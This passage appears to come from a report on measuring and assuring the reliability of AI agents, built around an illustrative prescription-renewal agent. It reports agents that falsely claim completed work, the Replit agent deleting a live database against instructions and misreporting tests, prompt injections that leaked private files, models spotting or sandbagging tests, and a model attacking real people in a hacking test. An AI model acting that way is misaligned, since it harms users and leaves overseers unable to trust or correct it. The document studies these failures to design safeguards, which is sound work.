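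An agent can falsely report that it has completed a task. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent had to verify a list of gyms. It noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

In ten of the runs, communication between agents broke down when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and the team then worked on the wrong question.

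**Faults in the surrounding software.** Wang and colleagues also searched a set of 58 failed runs for crashes. In 26 of them, the model supplier's content filter stopped the agent that directed the others. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who had originally labelled the runs mostly blamed another agent, often the one that browsed the web.

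Faults like these can hide the model's own mistakes. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents that a simulated audit system processed over 220 runs. The connections between the system's stages were so faulty that the monitors could not tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Several of the researchers work for a company in this field, and they tested only one early-stage system. Still, it seems sensible to repair the connections before concluding from a lack of alerts that the model is accurate.

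**Planted instructions.** Language models do not reliably separate their instructions from the other text they read, as Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which planted instructions led an agent to copy private files into a public project. In a benchmark that Syed and colleagues describe, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent using GPT-4, an older model. Average rates are a poor guide to the risk because an attacker can keep trying until something works. A patient could attack the renewal agent by writing a command on the label that the agent reads from a photograph.

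### Where the errors begin

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues traced the origins of 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly answering questions and writing programs. A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run, reading it in full and completing a form with 38 fields, including where the earliest error behind the failure entered, what evidence contradicted it and how the agents responded.

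The researchers have no figure for how often people would agree with Claude's annotations, but they have a partial check because people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs, which is compatible with the human labels because an error can enter before the decisive mistake. It chose a later step in 11 runs.

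The errors occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came much later. In 40 runs, the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information. In another 25 it invented something, and in ten it misread or dropped an observation. Misread observations typically became visible after about eight steps, compared with five for inventions.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, yet no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption that had caused the error. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough to recover in only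 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restart would have repeated it.

These figures come only from runs that failed. If an agent had noticed and corrected its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample, so the study doesn't show how often agents recover. The 72% figure is more useful, because it suggests that a checker reading the record would often have had something to find. Claude judged that an independent reviewer could have found the error in 74% of the runs, but nobody reran them with a reviewer in place. Claude also had the information that every run had failed. A reviewer watching a live run would not have it, and would raise some false alarms.

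An earlier taxonomy, MAST, classifies failures by their symptoms. Cemri, Pan and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and based it on runs that people had read and labelled. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems with the specification of tasks and roles, breakdowns between agents, and missing or faulty verification.

Wang and colleagues applied the MAST labels to their own runs and found that the same symptom could have different origins. They labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification", of which 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with made-up information, six with a corrupted handover, four with a misread observation and two with a defective task description. If the renewal agent's final check passes an order it should have stopped, the missing step depends on the original error. If the agent invented a test result, the check should have included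 a search for its source. If another agent passed on the wrong patient's request, the check should have included the original request. MAST has the firmer basis in human judgment, but a designer choosing a safeguard also needs to know where the error started.

### A deleted database

None of the runs in the sample changed a system outside the test environment, so they provide little evidence about the damage agents can do. A better example comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it.

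Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. Around the ninth day, it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's rollback function. Earlier in the project, the agent had also created about 4,000 records of fictional people and given misleading reports of its tests.

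When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked after its queries returned no data. A model can write a plausible explanation whatever the real cause was, so an investigator should rely on the log of commands instead. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and announced a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing any code. This account rests mainly on Lemkin's posts and Replit's response, not on an independent investigation.

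The incident combines a lost constraint, an action without authority, invented data and false reports, all failures described above. The ban on changes existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still change the live database. In a fault tree, the agent's command would be a single-event cut set. Separating the databases adds a barrier that doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

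Agents in a hospital or a chemical plant could well fail for the same reasons as agents in office software. A wrong assumption about the state of the world brought down the Mars Polar Lander, which had no language model, and an agent can be given excessive access to a valve as easily as to a database. The frequencies of failure don't carry over, because they depend on the model, the tools and the task. Physical equipment may also have protection that office software lacks, such as a relief valve that opens whatever the computer commands, but mistakes are often harder to undo. Lemkin got the records back, but restoring a pharmacy's database doesn't help a patient who has already swallowed the wrong tablet.

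### A failure table for the renewal agent

The following table applies the eight kinds of failure to the illustrative renewal agent. The entries are invented, and the table leaves out frequencies because an invented agent has no failure data.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | How staff or software would notice | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The patient skips the allergy question and the model fills in "none" | The patient receives a medicine that causes a reaction | The log contains no answer from the patient | Software rejects any entry without a source |
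| Misread observation | The model reads 10/01 as 1 October | Full dose for a patient with failing kidneys | The date in the notes differs from the laboratory's | The interlock gets the date directly from the laboratory |
| Action beyond authority | The ordering tool accepts any dose | The agent raises the dose without a clinician | The order differs from the last prescription | The tool accepts only the existing drug and dose |
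| Lost constraint | The list of excluded medicines drops out of a long conversation | The agent renews an excluded medicine | A comparison of orders with the list | The interlock keeps its own copy of the list |
| False report of completion | The agent reports a referral that it never sent | The patient runs out of medicine | Clinicians receive fewer referrals than the agent reports | The request stays open until a clinician's system confirms receipt |
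| Breakdown between agents | One agent's summary omits that a hospital stopped the medicine | The patient starts taking it again | The summary differs from the record | The ordering agent reads the record itself |
| Fault in surrounding software | The model's reply fails to arrive and the harness enters "approve" | An order goes out that no agent decided on | The log contains an order but no decision | A missing reply sends the request to a clinician |
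| Planted instruction | A photographed label contains a command to approve | The agent skips its questions and sends the order | The log shows an order without the required questions | The interlock requires completed answers before any order |

In most rows, someone notices the failure by comparing the agent's account with a record that the agent did not write. The comparison won't reveal the failure if that record is also wrong. If the laboratory files a result under the wrong patient, for example, the agent and the interlock will both use that result.

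Some of the signals also come too late unless software checks them before the order is sent. A weekly comparison of orders with the list of excluded medicines would find the mistake only after patients had started taking the tablets. A missing referral is the easiest failure to overlook because there is no wrong order to find. If the agent referred 28% of its 10,000 daily requests, the share that Doctronic's system referred in Utah, and one referral in 1,000 never arrived, about three patients a day would be waiting for a clinician who didn't know they had been referred.

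## Testing whether an agent meets the target

To learn whether an agent stays within its target, testers have to run it on many cases and count the dangerous failures, because a failure table lists what could go wrong but not how often it happens. Developers usually publish the share of benchmark tasks that an agent completes instead, but two agents with the same share can carry very different risks.

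### What average accuracy hides

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The first always fails on the same tenth of them, while the second fails on any task about one time in ten. Staff who worked out which tasks defeat the first agent could send those to a person. No such rule would help with the second, because its failures could fall anywhere. Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics to bring out differences of this kind, in four groups:

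- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of one task end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrive in another format or a user rephrases the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when right than when wrong.
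- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious those violations are.

The score for consistent outcomes is the (2*p* − 1)² described earlier. For robustness, the researchers divide the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests therefore scores 0.75. For predictability they use a version of the Brier score:

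1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence costs 0.81, while one given with 50% confidence costs only 0.25. The safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits one violation of the worst kind in every 100 runs scores 0.99. That sounds excellent, but if each such violation seriously harmed a patient, the agent would exceed the example's target a thousandfold.

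Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They kept 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

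Over those two years, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, though some still had trouble when the same request was worded differently. Newer models reported average confidence closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. A prescription agent needs to make that distinction to decide when to hand a case over. If it is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every case, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a clinician cannot tell which five cases in 100 to check.

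Rabanser and colleagues accept that developers could eventually make agents consistent just by making them more capable, because a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but no model they tested is close to perfect. Their study has weaknesses. It covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the violations. Five runs are also too few to measure consistency accurately. If an agent succeeds at a task exactly half the time, its consistency score should be 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2 by chance. The researchers also turned off random sampling where they could, so the same agents may vary more in ordinary use.

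*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for newer models on a simpler test. Its 544 questions are ones most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and they come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly across repeated tries.

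The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. It also involves no tools or long tasks. Google's announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, adds that models had improved significantly on it over the previous six months. The remaining errors still matter in pharmacy, where an agent may have to read a dose from a photographed label. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

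### The rule of three

Benchmarks like these help in choosing between agents, but they contain far too few cases to show that an agent meets the example's target. A short calculation gives the number needed.

If a dangerous failure happens in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

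*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the rate. The times in the table assume the example's 10,000 renewals a day.

| Renewals without a serious harm | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 | 36 minutes |
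| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 days |

The first row shows the number of prescriptions in each medicine group that doctors must check before Utah's trial moves on to later review. Even if all 250 proved harmless, the true rate of harmful prescriptions could still be 1.2%, or 1,200 times the example's target.

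An agent that only just met the target would usually fail the 300,000-case test, because it would cause three serious harms on average over that many renewals and have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even an agent ten times safer than the target would have a 26% chance of causing at least one. An agent that causes one harm may still meet the target, but the number of cases required rises to about 474,000, and a second harm raises it to about 630,000. Testers have to fix these rules in advance, because the 95% confidence level doesn't hold if they keep testing until the figures look good.

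The calculation also assumes that follow-up finds every harm. If it finds only half, the service needs 600,000 renewals with no detected harm instead of 300,000.

Testers need fewer cases if they concentrate on dangerous ones. In the earlier illustration, the agent was allowed to miss at most one in 250 requests from patients whose kidneys could no longer cope with the usual dose. To show that it meets this limit, testers need 750 such requests without a miss. We assumed that these make up 1% of all requests, so testers would have to wait for about 75,000 requests to collect enough, but they can pick the 750 out of old records in advance. This works only for dangers somebody has already thought of.

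### Rates too low to test

No test of this kind could show that an agent meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, the agent would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years on 1,000 computers running day and night.

For this reason the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They also considered ways round the problem. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix mistakes, but that still takes too much testing. Another is to run several separately written versions of a program, but the calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently, the same assumption that undermines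 voting between copies of an agent.

Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini gave an example of why. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees *n* clean cases should put the chance that the next *m* are also clean at about *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 300,000 clean renewals, the chance of another 300,000 is only about 50%. People can reasonably be more confident than that only if they have grounds other than the test, such as knowing how the system works.

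The example's target is much less strict than aviation's. A busy prescription service would handle 300,000 renewals in a month, so it could collect enough cases to test the target. The harder problem is that an untested agent would be treating patients while the service collected the evidence.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars faced the same problem, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, quantified in 2016. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the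 public used them.

Ten years later, Waymo reports having driven almost that distance, with 271.3 million miles covered without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. But the figure of 275 million assumed no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. This death counts regardless of blame, because Waymo includes crashes whoever caused them. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out that the company still lacks the mileage to report fatal crashes separately.

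Less severe crashes are common enough to count.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes could occur by chance if the true average were as high as about nine, but not if it were 58.

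The measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo calculates its benchmark from police reports and mileage on similar roads, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to the figure for serious injuries.

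The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has published its own study of Waymo's robotaxis, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. According to Clubic, the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, but in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

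In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that overall figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city streets the company has mapped in advance.

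The first objection weakens the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in an equally well-equipped car, but not the practical case for the cars, since Waymo rides replace trips with old cars and distracted drivers. Koopman's objection is harder to answer, because the cars could easily have a good average over 271 million miles and still get one situation wrong every time.

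A prescription service could use the same method, counting frequent, moderate harms instead of waiting for deaths, but the data would be harder to collect. A crash is usually obvious at once, and federal rules require Waymo to report it, whereas a bleed three weeks after a renewal may look like part of the patient's illness. No one has a good figure for how often clinicians' own renewals cause harm, either. And Waymo gathered most of its evidence after it began carrying passengers, as Kalra and Paddock had expected.

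### Why good results expire

Test results can become outdated when conditions change, even if the system stays the same. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. Its figures for city streets could not have revealed these problems, and federal data for Phoenix contained no crash connected with freeway construction, so crash counts would have given no warning.

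For the renewal agent, the equivalent might be a new hospital that writes dates differently, or patients who learn which answers get a prescription renewed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at intervals and varying them by renaming fields, rearranging data and making tools fail.

Changes to the agent are the bigger difficulty. Pan and colleagues recommend recording each change and retesting whatever it affects, which is manageable for a tool with a narrow purpose. But after a change to the model's weights, nobody can say which of its judgments have stayed the same, so in principle all of them need retesting. If the supplier updated the model every week, each version would handle only 70,000 of the example's renewals. Even a week without failures would show only that the failure rate was below 1 in 23,000, and the count would then start again. To show that the agent meets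 the target, the service would have to keep one version unchanged for at least a month.

Even a large test can miss rare cases. If the agent always misjudges a combination of drugs that appears once in a million renewals, a test of 300,000 has only a 26% chance of including it. A test also provides less evidence when its cases are related. Suppose the 300,000 renewals came from 60,000 patients with five medicines each, and an agent that misread a patient's record would get all five wrong. The test would then contain only 60,000 independent cases, and the bound would be 1 in 20,000.

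### When a model suspects a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. Recognising signs of a test may not change the agent's choices, but if it does, the results are a poor guide to what the agent will do with real patients.

Anthropic looked for signs of such changes in its model Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic did not publish whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct a test score for the effect.

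Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and that this weakens the tests as evidence, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can be worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack uninvolved real people during a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests new models before their release. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack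 would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A prescription agent that made this mistake would handle a real patient's prescription as if it were part of a test.

These findings come from hacking tests and from scenarios that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. A routine check of a kidney result gives a model much less reason to behave differently, and no one has measured the effect in that kind of work. It would still be sensible to remove obvious clues that a case is a test, such as patients with joke names or laboratory values that are all round numbers. Anthropic now builds some of its scenarios from real internal transcripts. Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable check than it used to be. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor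 models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Running silently, then releasing in stages

The most realistic test is silent running, in which the agent works through the same real requests as the clinicians but the harness blocks its orders, so its mistakes affect no one. At the volume in the example, 30 days would supply 300,000 cases. The ordering tool has to return its usual confirmation, or the agent could notice that its orders are being blocked.

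Nobody could review that many cases by hand. Even if reviewers read only the cases where the agent and the clinicians disagreed, a 5% disagreement rate would give them 15,000 to read. They would also need to sample the cases where both agreed, because both may have relied on the same incomplete record. During silent running, the agent also cannot question patients without revealing itself, and its orders are never carried out, so nobody learns how they would have affected patients.

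Only a real release can fill those gaps, and releasing the agent in stages limits the number of patients at risk. Utah's trial does this, with doctors checking a smaller share of prescriptions at each stage. One way to choose the size of a stage is the rule of three. After *n* renewals without serious harm, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* renewals could cause up to 3*m*/*n* serious harms on average. If each stage has a third as many renewals as have been completed so far, that upper limit is one serious harm per stage.

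Starting from 1,250 clean renewals, the service would need about 20 stages to reach 300,000. If staff waited three weeks after each stage for delayed harms to appear, the release would take more than a year. The model would have to stay the same throughout, and few suppliers would keep one unchanged for that long. A service could move faster by counting silent cases towards the record, at least for the kinds of wrong order that a reviewer can recognise on the page.

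### Proving the simple parts

For a small piece of ordinary software, engineers can sometimes replace sampling with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification for every possible input. Nobody can write a specification for judging whether a patient's tiredness is a side effect, but an interlock is a much better candidate for proof. Engineers might prove, for example, that no order leaves the system unless the medicine is on the agreed list, the dose matches the last prescription and the laboratory has reported a recent kidney test.

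Such a proof holds whatever the model produces, so it covers planted instructions, rare drug combinations, and models that behave differently under test. It still holds after a model update, as long as nobody changes the interlock. It does not cover a kidney result filed under the wrong patient, or a dangerous medicine that someone left on the list.

A proof can also greatly reduce the testing an agent needs. Suppose 3,000 clean cases show that the agent proposes an order the interlock should block less than once in 1,000 requests, and engineers are 99% sure the interlock has no fault. The chance that a forbidden order gets through is at most 1 in 1,000 multiplied by 1 in 100, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is safer here than for two imperfect checkers, which may both fail on the same difficult patient. An interlock without a fault works for every patient, and whether it has a fault doesn't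 depend on the next request. The 99% is still a judgment, though, and the result applies only to harms the interlock can block.

### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone, so engineers in several industries combine them in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI, a "reliability case", which also lists the events after which its owners must renew the evidence. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and uses its crash figures as a check afterwards.

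Part of a safety case for the illustrative renewal agent might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom approves a dose that the patient's kidneys cannot cope with | 750 such requests from old records without a miss | A new model, prompt or tool |
| No order leaves for a medicine outside the agreed list | Formal proof of the interlock | Any change to the interlock or the list |
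| The agent behaves in service as it did in tests | Silent running on 300,000 live requests | A new hospital or group of patients |
| Patients whose requests the agent refers hear from a clinician in time | Waiting times in the referral queue | A rise in referrals or a shortage of staff |

Setting out the argument this way makes gaps easier to see. For example, the second claim gives little support unless another claim shows that the list is right.

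A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who drew it up had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. A team that has watched its agent complete 300,000 clean renewals could easily make the same assumption. It would do well to hire someone from outside the team to look for false claims in its safety case.

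## Measuring what human reviewers catch

Many safety cases rely on a person, such as a clinician who approves each prescription before the pharmacy fills it. Like an interlock, that person is a safeguard, and anyone who relies on a safeguard needs to know how often it fails. The most important measure of a reviewer is the miss rate, which in this example is the share of dangerous prescriptions the clinician approves. Organisations already depend heavily on human reviewers. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 agent systems in use, of which 74% rely mainly on human evaluation and 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

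### The reviewer as a component

Suppose the example agent proposes a seriously harmful order once in every 2,000 renewals, or five times a day at the assumed volume. To meet the assumed target of one in 100,000, a reviewer would have to stop 49 of every 50 harmful orders. If the reviewer stopped only four in five, one renewal in 10,000 would still cause serious harm, ten times the target.

Approval rates, such as those from Utah's trial, don't measure the share of dangerous orders that reviewers miss, just as an agent's overall accuracy can be high even if it makes rare dangerous errors. Someone who approved all 10,000 renewals without reading them would be right 99.95% of the time. To estimate a miss rate, testers need orders they already know to be dangerous. They also need to count the safe orders the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have a miss rate of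 zero.

A reviewer's miss rate varies with the kind of error, how often errors turn up and how many orders the reviewer has already read, whereas an interlock treats the same order the same way throughout a shift.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested grade was right, the most experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they graded about 46% correctly, and the least experienced graded 20% correctly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own. A request for approval shows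 the reviewer the machine's decision from the start.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Volunteers missed about 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. In the illustration above, only one order in 2,000 is dangerous.

If an agent asks for permission dozens of times an hour and the right answer is nearly always yes, users tend to develop approval fatigue and stop reading the requests. A clinician working through a queue of renewals would have hundreds of orders to approve, hardly any of them dangerous, with a recommendation already on the screen.

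Better automation can make human oversight harder, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automatic system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. Bainbridge was writing about industrial processes, where automation left operators with little to do in normal running and the hardest problems when something failed. Passi and Singh similarly argue that an AI agent that works nearly all the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

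A better agent can still reduce overall harm when reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose an improved agent proposes a harmful order once in 20,000 renewals instead of once in 2,000, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 60% because errors have become so rare. The rate of serious harm to patients falls from one in 10,000 renewals to about one in 33,000, so a tenfold improvement in the agent makes the service only about three times as safe. Multiplying the new agent's error rate by the old miss rate would give one in 100,000, which would lead to the wrong conclusion that the service met its target.

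### Experiments with agents

Most of the findings on bias and vigilance come from studies of machines other than AI agents. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people control an AI agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and spending. They all dealt with the same 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

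Some participants approved or refused each action. For others, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant to decide. The remaining participants set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Person approves every action | Model screens actions first | Person writes rules first |
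|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Requests for excessive actions that people approved | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
| Share of all excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven excessive actions to human reviewers, who approved 46% of them. Answering 10 requests instead of 18 did not improve the reviewers' decisions, but 18 requests may be too few for fatigue to matter.

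Writing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. The 67% approval rate is not strictly comparable with the other two, because requests covered by a "never" rule were refused automatically and participants did not see them. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the assignment was not fully random. Even counting the automatic refusals, this group blocked the smallest share of excessive actions of the three. Participants in every group reported feeling well in control.

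The 40% approval rate among people asked to approve every action overstates how often they made a harmful mistake. Thirty of the 34 accepted a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%. Participants also had nothing real at stake, since they used imaginary accounts and earned $10 for about 11 minutes' work. On the other hand, more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants did not have to stay alert for a rare event.

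The miss rate was far higher in a much larger test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

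The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, though people who click through requests quickly are also more likely to reach 50. Anthropic had an interest in the results because it was arguing for its automatic check. The testers had no project to protect, so professionals would probably do better on their own work, but they would have to do much better to stop 49 out of 50 dangerous commands.

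The counts also suggest that the two safeguards did not fail independently. The automatic check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those, or about 5%. Of the 937 that it blocked, people refused 137, or about 15%. If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. Reviewers did worst on the commands for which they were the last safeguard, so an average miss rate can be too low for a reviewer who sees only what other safeguards have let through.

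#### Confidence is a poor guide

People often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, which the standard checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect or misread the evidence they had. A wrong renewal is also a silent defect, since an order for a dangerous dose looks like any other order.

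*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which participants checked the work of an agent that used a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

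The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a review system by how quick and reassuring its reviewers find it.

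### How people supervise agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what users of the same coding agent do outside experiments. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, going from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Users seem to move from human in the loop towards human on the loop as they gain experience.

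Anthropic regards the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the reasons were mostly mundane. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The figures don't show how many dangerous actions users overlooked.

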